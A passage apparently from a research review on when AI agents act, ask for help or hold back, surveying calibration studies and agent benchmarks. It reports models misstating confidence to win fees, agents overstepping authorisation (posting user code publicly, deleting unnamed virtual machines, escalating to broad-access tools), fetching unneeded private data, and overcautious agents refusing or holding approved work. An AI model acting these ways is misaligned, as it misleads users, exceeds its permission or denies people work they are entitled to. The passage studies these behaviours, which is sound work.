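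Every model was overconfident late in a task. On HotpotQA, Qwen's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. In ALFWorld, Llama's were 30 points too high during the first ten steps and 83 points too high during the last ten. One likely reason is that the attempts still running near the limit are mostly failing ones. Of the HotpotQA attempts that ended after three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of those that used all six. The agents did not lower their forecasts nearly enough to reflect this decline.

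In ALFWorld, both models were on average underconfident in their individual steps but overconfident about finishing the task. Yet they gave their first mistaken action an average confidence of about 0.85, and at most one in ten attempts containing such a mistake succeeded. The agent often recovered a workable plan, but by then it had used too many steps.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compares three ways of prompting five models for their confidence. The simplest asks for a confidence score with each action and then drops it from the agent's history. The second keeps past scores and explanations in the history. Matsnev's own method also asks for a score for how incomplete the user's request is, and tells the agent to ask for clarification when that score reaches 0.5.

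All three methods produced overconfident agents. For GPT-5.1, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the methods and five sets of tasks, and every reliability curve lay below the diagonal. Matsnev concludes that the scores are useful for ranking cases but not as probabilities.

A high AUROC is not enough to show that an agent's confidence ranks its attempts well. Multiplying the confidence scores within each ALFWorld attempt gave GPT-5.1 an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, but multiplying random numbers in the same way gave 0.92 to 0.94. The product tends to be lower for longer attempts, which failed more often, so the confidence scores themselves may have contributed nothing. In a simulated web shop, however, the real scores beat a measure based only on length by 0.02 to 0.05.

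The separate score for incomplete requests also helped less than the headline figures suggest. Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks and used F1 to measure how well agents asked about only those tasks. F1 combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of needed questions that were asked. In ALFWorld, the new method averaged 0.68, against 0.39 for the simplest prompt and 0.50 for the one that keeps past scores, but an agent that asked about every task would score 0.67. In the web shop, the new method averaged only 0.46. Its prompt also explained what an incomplete request looks like and told the agent to ask, so the instructions alone could account for much of the improvement.

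Average task success fell slightly with each addition to the prompt, from 28.6% to 27.8% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes this to the model dividing its reasoning between the task and the extra scores. With 100 tasks per setting, drops this small could be due to chance.

### Recalibration and its limits

If an agent's scores are wrong in a consistent way, a developer can recalibrate them. To do this, the developer uses past cases with known results to fit a rule that converts each score into the success rate observed at that score. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never decrease, so a higher original score never gets a lower corrected score. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling fit smooth curves with one or two adjustable numbers.

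Recalibration can work with little data. On HotpotQA, Lin and colleagues found that 25 attempts with known results were enough to improve on Qwen's raw calibration in about three quarters of their trials, and 200 were enough almost every time. With all the data, ECE fell from 0.125 to 0.028. Discrimination didn't improve at any sample size.

Recalibration that keeps the scores in order can't separate cases that the original scores mixed up. In an extreme example, recalibration cut the ECE of Llama's forecasts in ALFWorld from 0.650 to less than 0.001 by giving nearly every case the same probability, about 11%. The forecasts were then calibrated but couldn't distinguish a failing attempt from a good one.

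The low ECE on HotpotQA also concealed overconfidence in the late steps. Lin and colleagues had fitted one rule to all steps together, and early underconfidence partly cancelled late overconfidence in the pooled data. The rule reduced the early errors but left the late ones almost unchanged. A separate rule for each stage would address this, but few attempts reach the late stages, so there would be little data to fit the rules for those stages.

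Recalibration also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. Suppose a developer has corrected an agent's scores on laptops where 90% of such folders are disposable, so that folders scored 0.995 are disposable 99.5% of the time. She then moves the agent to a research group's server, where only half are disposable. If the evidence is otherwise equally informative, Bayes' rule divides the odds by nine, from 199 to about 22, and the true probability is 0.957. The agent still assigns 0.995 and deletes at once, losing about 0.64 compared with checking. The scores would not reveal the change, so the developer would discover it only from the results.

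### Limiting missed help directly

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that learns from results and doesn't need accurate probabilities. It covers any kind of support, such as querying a database, getting more facts or asking a person for advice. The agent still produces the final output, so using this support counts as gathering information rather than deferring.

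The missed-support error is how often the agent goes without support when support would have improved the output. The best policy that keeps this error below a chosen limit asks for support when the probability that it would help is above some threshold.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so the method uses a rough score and adjusts the threshold as it goes:

1. The agent drafts an answer, and the program scores how likely support is to improve it.
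2. If the score reaches the threshold, the agent gets support.
3. If it doesn't, the agent still gets support at random with a small probability μ. Without these random requests, the program would never find out about the cases it misses.
4. When support turns out to have helped, the program moves the threshold. It lowers the threshold a lot if the request was a random one, and raises it a little otherwise.

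With a target of 10% and μ = 0.1, a helpful random request lowers the threshold 80 times as far as any other helpful request raises it. These changes cancel out when one in nine helpful cases falls below the threshold. The agent makes random requests in a tenth of those cases, which leaves a missed-support error of exactly 10%.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error approaches the target no matter how the tasks change or how bad the score is, though a bad score makes the agent ask more often. The guarantee is weak over short periods. With μ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the largest term in its margin of error is 59 percentage points after 1,000 cases where support would have helped, and 6 points after 100,000.

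In practice the error settled much faster. They tested three models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. In each of the 12 combinations, they let the model decide for itself when to get support, then used its missed-support error as the target. In all 12, the model used less support with a score learned from the text of each task than when it decided for itself. The model's raw confidence was an unreliable score, and sometimes led to far more requests than the model's own decisions.

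The experiments used correct answers to judge whether support had helped. A deployed agent often won't have them, so Kiyani and colleagues suggest counting any change in the output as an improvement when the support is reliable. Their measure also treats all missed cases alike. An agent could meet a 10% target and still fail to get help with the one deletion that destroys a month of work, so the method suits frequent decisions with modest and similar stakes.

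*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) studies the case where one mistake can be ruinous. In general, an agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually unless it keeps asking its mentor for help at a steady rate forever. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and the agent can apply what it learns to similar cases, the agent can ask less and less often and still do nearly as well as the mentor.

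### Agents that gain from sounding sure

Recalibration assumes that an agent's wrong probabilities are honest mistakes. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an agent that knows its chance of success on each task but may misreport it. The agent reports high or low confidence, and the user either pays it a fee to do the task or does it herself. The agent earns the fee even if it fails. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and sees its performance only on tasks she gives it.

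They prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in their two-round model. An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high report. Bluffing would then not harm the agent's reputation, so an agent that cares about fees would bluff.

They then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it the true probability that it would succeed at each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. A report of high confidence from this model therefore multiplies the odds that it would probably complete the task by only about 1.8, whereas the same report from an honest agent would make that certain.

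The model also overstated its own chances of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. When it was asked directly, its confidence averaged 82%, but only 73% of its answers were correct. With fees at stake, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 points to 19.2. The model discriminated less well between right and wrong answers too, as its average confidence was only 13.9 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, down from 28.5.

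Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model exaggerates could recalibrate its reports, but she would recover only 29% of that loss because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

The experiment made the fee explicit, so it doesn't show that deployed agents exaggerate to win work. Arghal and colleagues suspect that training on user approval could create a similar incentive without anyone intending it. A developer who tested this model only by asking how sure it was would have found half the overconfidence it showed when its answer determined whether it got the job.

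## What current agents do: acting too soon and holding back too much

Researchers have recently tested when language models act, ask or hold back, with conflicting results. In some tests, models guess at missing facts or do things that nobody authorised, while in others they refuse work that the user has clearly approved. A few models do both. None of the tests includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI reports takes fewer destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest agents may therefore act wrongly less often than the rates below suggest.

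### Thresholds inferred from choices

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured thresholds most directly, testing eight models that could only act or escalate. The models predicted whether guests would keep hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would find Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each prompt stated an accuracy figure based on a simple rule's track record on similar cases. A model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

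The basic instructions gave no costs, but each model's threshold implies a cost ratio. Chow's rule sets the threshold at 1 − c/H, where c is the cost of an escalation and H is the cost of a mistake. A model with a threshold of 81% therefore behaves as if a mistake were about 5.3 times as bad as an escalation, since 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3.

| Model | Implicit threshold | How bad a mistake seems, relative to an escalation |
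|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | no finite ratio |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | no finite ratio |

Model size doesn't explain the differences in threshold. The larger Qwen model's threshold was 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while the larger GPT model's was 38 points lower. If a lender switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini without changing its instructions, the new model would decide many more applications alone. The right threshold depends on the lender's costs, so neither model's is wrong in itself. But if a mistake is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should act at a stated accuracy of 85%, and four of these eight models would usually escalate.

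Most of the models also overestimated their own accuracy. Their self-estimates, inferred from how often they escalated when no accuracy was stated, were too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Qwen3.5-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 4 Maverick were each overconfident on at least three quarters of the case types they faced. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were usually underconfident.

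Confidence and caution can vary independently because caution also depends on how heavily a model weighs mistakes, which the instructions did not specify. This is how Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B could both have thresholds above 100% even though they misjudged their accuracy in opposite directions.

A model's threshold probably varies with the kind of decision. In another task, six of the models predicted whom people would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable accident. Qwen3.5-9B escalated 68% of these cases, even though 61% of its predictions were right and its overall threshold was only 56%. It may have treated a mistake about lives as worse than one about hotel bookings, which would be sensible.

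### Coding agents that lack a fact

Those models had the rule's failure rate in their prompt, but a working agent often has to detect missing information by itself. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 150 programming tasks and 150 database query tasks, each with three to five planted gaps, for a total of 1,131. About 42% of the gaps are missing values, as when a user wants a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and the remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

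The agent can question a simulated person, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about a planted gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Most gaps become apparent only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% with only the task description.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of gaps that the agent's questions uncover, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant:

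Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent uncovers four of them by asking 50 questions, of which only four are relevant. Its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 0.08, so its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.145. Scoring by the ordinary average, which is 0.44, would reward agents for asking about everything.

In the results below, a model solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

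| Model and task | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
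| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The models could do most of the work once they had the facts, so they failed mainly at finding the missing information. The drop is steep partly because an agent has to fill every gap to solve a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of uncovering each of four gaps, it will uncover all four only 14% of the time.

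Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and the patterns differed by model family. The GPT models rarely noticed a gap and typically called the right tool with the wrong values, then carried on. Giving them a way to ask made little difference. Gemini uncovered nearly as many gaps as Claude in the database tasks, but its questions were broader and less relevant. Claude often noticed that it was stuck. In 45% of the failures attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude acknowledged the problem in its written reasoning but submitted an answer anyway.

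The GPT pattern looks like a bad probability estimate, because a model that doesn't detect a gap won't lower its confidence in its answer. Claude's looks more like a bad threshold, because it detected the uncertainty and went ahead anyway. The evidence for the Claude explanation is weaker, because the analysis includes attempts in which the agent had no way to ask and could finish only by guessing.

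Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight whatever the stakes. If a question takes the user five seconds and a wrong program wastes her day, asking 50 questions to uncover four gaps may be worthwhile. In the programming tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 but solved the most. The benchmark also can't measure how often agents ask when nothing is missing, because it includes only tasks that models almost never solved without asking.

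### Actions that may need permission

An agent can know every relevant fact and still need consent. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) covers both missing facts and missing consent. A model reads an instruction, some context and one proposed action, then chooses whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. Ten models judged each of 156 scenarios five times. Five of the models came from OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and 20B. The others were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B.

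Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, each intended to vary one feature. In one pair, a user tells the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the Trash or to delete it permanently. In another, the user asks the agent either to move a meeting or only to review the calendar, and the agent proposes to move the meeting in both cases.

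| Change within the pair | Effect on how often models act, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Scope: the user didn't ask for this action | −78 to −100 |
| Stakes: a mistake would do more harm | 0 to −65 |
| Reversibility: nobody can undo the action | −17 to −63 |
| Visibility: other people will see the result | −17 to +2 |

Higher stakes and irreversibility both increase H, so models should act less often, and nearly all of them did. The measured sizes of these effects are unreliable because 13 of the 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, the measured effect of higher stakes fell from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

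The models treated scope almost as an absolute rule, but the three computer-science students who labelled every scenario did not. Their votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53% when the user hadn't requested the action. In 8 of the 12 pairs, most of the students would still have acted.

The models acted in 20% to 59% of the scenarios where the students' majority label was not to act, and held back in 19% to 29% of those where it was to act. By that standard, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wrongly acted least often (20%) and wrongly held back most often (29%). GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly held back least often (19%), but it acted in 55% of the scenarios where most students wouldn't have.

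Agreement with the labels can be misleading. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a rule that looks only for certain words. It requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. If not, it asks for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise it acts. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, yet its choice changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models changed in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of pairs. Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, at 73.4%, but it acted equally often at low and high stakes in all 12 pairs that varied the stakes.

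But more change isn't always better. The students' votes moved in the intended direction in only 20 of the 48 pairs, fewer than for any model, although three votes are too few to show small shifts.

How often a model acts also depends on how the question is worded. Pochampally gave each model 48 of the scenarios in five formats, including a short menu of choices, a version written like a policy, and an open question. Changing the format shifted how often Claude Opus 4.8 acted by at most 4 percentage points, but shifted GPT-OSS-20B by as much as 52.5. A developer who measured GPT-OSS-20B's caution with one prompt would learn little about how cautious it is with another.

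### Judging an action and taking it

In a follow-up, the models received the same 48 scenarios as tasks to carry out with 15 simulated tools. They had to work out their own actions, with none proposed to them. They could always ask the user a question, but every model did so less often than when it was judging proposed actions.

| Model | Asked for permission when judging | Ended the task by asking |
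|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0% | 0.4% |

Flash-Lite asked most often when judging and second least often when acting, so a developer who chose it for its cautious judgements would get one of the least cautious agents. The judgements are still informative within each model, since each used the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it more readily approved the action.

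The judging prompt includes the question of whether the user has authorised the action and lists asking for permission among the answers. An agent with a task to finish has to raise that question itself. This may explain much of the drop, but the experiment can't confirm it because the two settings also differ in other ways. An agent could also avoid the need to ask by choosing a safer action than the one in the original scenario, but this seems to have been rare, since two reviewers found only six such cases among 200 tool calls.

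When agents did ask, they often mixed requests for permission with other questions. Pochampally answered each question with a plain "yes" to the action. The agent acted after 117 of the 120 questions that only asked for permission, but after only a third of those about timing, presumably because "yes" didn't specify when to act.

The models did much better when a written policy specified whether to act or ask. With such a policy, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored between 97% and 100%, and all six of their errors were unnecessary questions. They also made no mistakes in 17 decisions adapted from a customer-service benchmark with working tools. So their errors elsewhere probably come from having to guess what the user would want, rather than from an inability to follow rules.

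### Agents that do more than the user asked

Some agents look at private data they don't need. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each area. A banking agent needs one tool to check a balance, but it may also fetch the user's savings details and transaction history. The models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the request required. Precise requests led to almost no extra calls, while vague ones led to about 2.7 times the required number.

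These look-ups are checks, and one of their downsides is a loss of privacy for the user. An agent that ignores the downsides will look things up too often. Zhang and colleagues describe the behaviour with a threshold of 1/(1 + r), where r is how many times worse it is to leave out a necessary tool than to call an unnecessary one. This is Pauker and Kassirer's formula with r in place of B/H. With r = 9, an agent should call any tool that has more than a 10% chance of being necessary. A vague request makes more tools moderately likely to be necessary, which fits the results. But they offer the formula as an interpretation and didn't measure what probabilities the models assigned.

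*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies overreach of all kinds using AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks derived from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one task, the user wants help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's code there. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks. They overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and set-up.

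In matched tasks, agents overstepped almost as often when the unauthorised action would do direct harm (17.9% of runs) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. If they overstepped because they weighed B against H and set the threshold too low, they should have done so noticeably less when the harm was greater. They may instead not have noticed that they were crossing a boundary. That would fit OpenAI's explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol treated anything the user hadn't clearly prohibited as allowed.

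Agents overstepped less often when malicious instructions were planted in the task (17.6%) than when they faced ordinary pressures (23.5%). More reasoning had no overall effect on overreach. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking probably helped, because the simulated user rejected any unauthorised proposal, but agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways.

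A failed tool call can make an agent less careful as well. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a choice between tools with narrow access and tools with broad access, all of which could do the job. Six models used a broad tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%. In five scenarios it chose a broad tool first, in 13 it switched to one after one narrow tool failed, and in 35 it switched after two failed. The failures were all temporary faults, such as connection errors.

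### Agents that refuse approved work

In a benchmark of workplace decisions, holding back too much was by far the more common error. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) showed models a proposed action and the evidence for it, and had them either let it proceed or hold it for review. Across 106 scenarios and 30 combinations of model and reasoning level, the models held 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0% of those that shouldn't have.

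That imbalance doesn't prove overcaution, because an agent with a threshold of 0.95 should make many more needless holds than wrong approvals. Scenarios in which somebody has already checked the risk provide better evidence. Some of these are mirror images of well-known incidents. In a scenario modelled on Australia's Robodebt scandal, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 combinations correctly held the notices. In the mirror image, one person owes 2,840 Australian dollars, and signed checks confirm the debt and the legal authority to collect it, but 24 of the 30 still held the notice. Overall, the models were right on 98.5% of the incidents and 63.8% of the mirror images.

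The instructions may have caused some of these holds. They told every model to involve a human when an action was external, sensitive, costly or hard to reverse, and a debt notice is at least external and sensitive. When the majority view of three independent raters replaces the benchmark owners' labels, the rate of needless holds rises to 41.1%, but the gap between incidents and mirrors shrinks from about 35 points to about 4. Both sets of labels support the claim that models hold back too much, but it is much less certain that resemblance to a famous incident misleads them.

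Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, found overcaution in agents that were using tools. They wrote 1,000 sets of four related tasks, which include authorised work that looks risky and unauthorised work that looks routine. Results for five of the 17 systems illustrate the range:

| System | Completes risky-looking authorised tasks | Blocks routine-looking unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
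| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed most of the authorised tasks, so the ordinary version must have failed many of them out of caution rather than inability. The uncensored version also let through far more forbidden actions, as expected from a lower threshold. Kimi K3 blocked as many forbidden actions as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as much authorised work. A change of threshold alone can't achieve this, so Kimi K3 must be better at telling authorised tasks from forbidden ones, or at carrying out the tasks it accepts.

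The software around a model also affects how cautiously it acts. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks in the Codex framework and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which pushes an agent to keep using its tools until it finishes. The share of unauthorised actions it blocked hardly changed.

Yang and colleagues adapted their authorised requests from harmful ones and kept some of the suspicious features. In real use, most such requests may be malicious, in which case an agent that can't verify the authorisation has some reason to decline. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models can't tell authorised requests from similar harmful ones than of how often they refuse ordinary work.

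### Why the results conflict

| Benchmark | What the model does | What the cases are like | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | Acts | Every task lacks necessary facts | Asks too little |
| DelegationBench | Judges, then acts in a follow-up | Everyday actions, some without clear permission | Acts too soon (nine of ten models) |
| OverAct | Chooses tools | Ordinary requests that involve private data | Looks up too much |
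| AuthorizationBench | Acts | Tasks with an unauthorised action within reach | Oversteps |
| SteerBench-Work | Judges | Actions that resemble known incidents or carry visible risks | Holds back too much |
| AgentBoundary | Acts | Authorised work that looks harmful, and the reverse | Holds back too much |

Task type explains much of the disagreement. Claude Opus 4.8 was tested on both benchmarks that had models judge a proposed action and counted both kinds of error, DelegationBench and SteerBench-Work. It wrongly held back at similar rates, 21% in DelegationBench and 20% to 24% in SteerBench-Work. But it approved 40% of the actions it should have stopped in DelegationBench and only 2% in SteerBench-Work. Many of the dangerous actions in SteerBench-Work are modeled on public disasters, whereas those in DelegationBench are things like buying or deleting something without quite enough permission.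 Models seem to respond strongly to signs of danger, so they miss problems that look ordinary and stop at safe actions that look alarming. Some benchmarks also can't measure how often agents hold back for no reason, because AuthorizationBench counts only overreach and every task in HiL-Bench is incomplete as given.

The follow-up to DelegationBench found that the same model can show different levels of caution depending on whether it is judging or acting. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in AgentBoundary were also acting and still held back a great deal. Acting may make an agent less likely to think of asking, but do little to weaken its reaction to a request that looks harmful. Nobody has yet tested this by having the same models both judge and carry out AgentBoundary's tasks.

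Whether an agent's choice counts as an error also depends on **who labels the right answer**. OverAct counts every tool call beyond the literal request as an error. When people rated 340 of those extra calls, they found 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% welcome. For vague requests, the welcome share rose to 16%. The students who labelled DelegationBench read instructions more loosely. For example, a model might decline to move a meeting because the user had asked only for a review of the calendar. That would be correct by OverAct's standard, but the students would have called it overcautious in most such cases.

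Better labels still wouldn't determine the right threshold, which depends on B and H. SteerBench-Work comes closest to including them, because its secondary score counts a mistake up to four times as heavily when the action is hard to reverse. For the other benchmarks, a developer has to supply B and H. In DelegationBench, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly approved about 28 more actions than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and needlessly held about seven fewer. Sol is the better judge only if a needless hold is more than about four times as bad as a wrong action, which is rarely true when the action is deleting files. But the developer would also have to measure how both models behave when they carry out tasks themselves. Flash-Lite asked in 4% of tasks and Sol in 16%.

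## How developers set and train the thresholds

A developer who has worked out B and H still has to make an agent act on them. Developers can shape the model's behavior through written rules, prompts and training. They can also put software between the model and its tools that requires approval for certain actions, regardless of the model's output.

### Written rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document describing how OpenAI wants its models to behave. One example of a misunderstood task in it is an assistant deleting every file on a user's desktop when asked to tidy it. To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI wants the model to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions "as appropriate". OpenAI also wants the model to take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

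In September 2025 OpenAI added two rules for agents, summarised in its *Model Release Notes*. An agent may act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. OpenAI revised the document containing these rules again in August 2026, but the main changes it announced concern other subjects, such as how models should treat teenagers.

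| OpenAI's rule | Counterpart in the theory | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when an action depends on assumptions about the user's intent | Value of information | How likely the assumption is to be wrong, and how much a question would bother the user |
| Take extra care with steps that are hard to reverse | A larger H, so a higher action threshold | How much higher |
| Prefer reversible approaches | A smaller H, so a lower threshold | How much benefit to give up for reversibility |
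| Stay within the agreed scope | Permission, which confidence can't replace | What the user agreed to implicitly |

None of these rules contains a number, so "extra care" could mean a threshold of 0.9 or 0.999. This is probably unavoidable, because B and H vary so much between tasks and users. The rules can also conflict. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. The threshold formulas suggest that an agent could reconcile this with the advice to ask questions by asking only when a wrong guess would be hard to fix.

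OpenAI does specify which option to choose in one case: the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles (rules that no user or developer can override) conflict. Most of these principles are prohibitions, so doing nothing will usually break neither. OpenAI doesn't extend this default to ordinary tasks, and it would be a mistake in the case of the backup that may have failed.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the document. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rule about scope when it deleted virtual machines that its user had never named.

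### Permission tiers

Software can enforce a limit that a model might misjudge. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its personal agents pay with a saved card, according to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes. However confident the agent is, the user must review the merchant, items and total before each payment and approve it with a face or fingerprint scan.

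Requiring this for every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so developers sort actions into tiers. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose what they call a delegation envelope, a set of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. An action is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions:

- It is what the user asked for.
- It rests on evidence the organisation accepts.
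- It follows a permitted procedure.
- The agent has the authority to do it.

The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and either escalates or does nothing outside it. For example, a travel agent can rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200. It may also hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It asks if the increase is close to the cap, and it needs approval for any international change.

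The agent often can't be sure that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require the probability that they do to be at least α(R), where R is the severity of the action and α never falls as R rises. Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, H/(B + H), behaves this way if B is fixed and severity means H. An agent can miss the threshold even when each condition is very likely to hold. If each holds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, all four hold with probability 0.92, which is below a threshold of 0.95.

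The weakness of this rule is that it omits B. Suppose a faulty program is erasing customers' records and an agent could stop it by cutting power to the server. This is a severe action, so α would require near certainty, but waiting would do more harm, so the threshold should be low. The organisation would have to foresee such emergencies and put them inside the envelope.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that permitted steps can add up to a forbidden sequence. An employee may be allowed to draft a payment instruction, or to approve one, but not to do both for the same payment. A system that checks each action separately would miss the violation. Their proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

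### How much permission people give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on what users do when they can choose. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and almost a million tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public interface.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. Correcting an agent afterwards spares users from approving hundreds of harmless actions, and it works well as long as they can undo the harmful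 ones. The differences could also arise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes, or because people who were uneasy about the agent stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason it stopped was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), which is close to deferring. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get missing credentials or access in 12%, and to request approval in 11%.

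Anthropic counted Claude's questions without judging whether they were needed, so the study can't show where Claude's threshold is or whether it is right. An agent with a sensible threshold would ask more on harder tasks, but so would an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions, chosen at random, because harder tasks involve more decisions.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls made through the public interface appeared to be irreversible. If that is accurate, a rule requiring approval only for irreversible actions would rarely interrupt most users. But it would constantly interrupt users whose agents email customers all day, because a sent email can't be undone.

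The figures have other limits. They come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Claude itself classified the calls, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests. Because the classifier saw each call separately, it could have missed harm that builds up over several reversible steps.

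### Approval fatigue and auto mode

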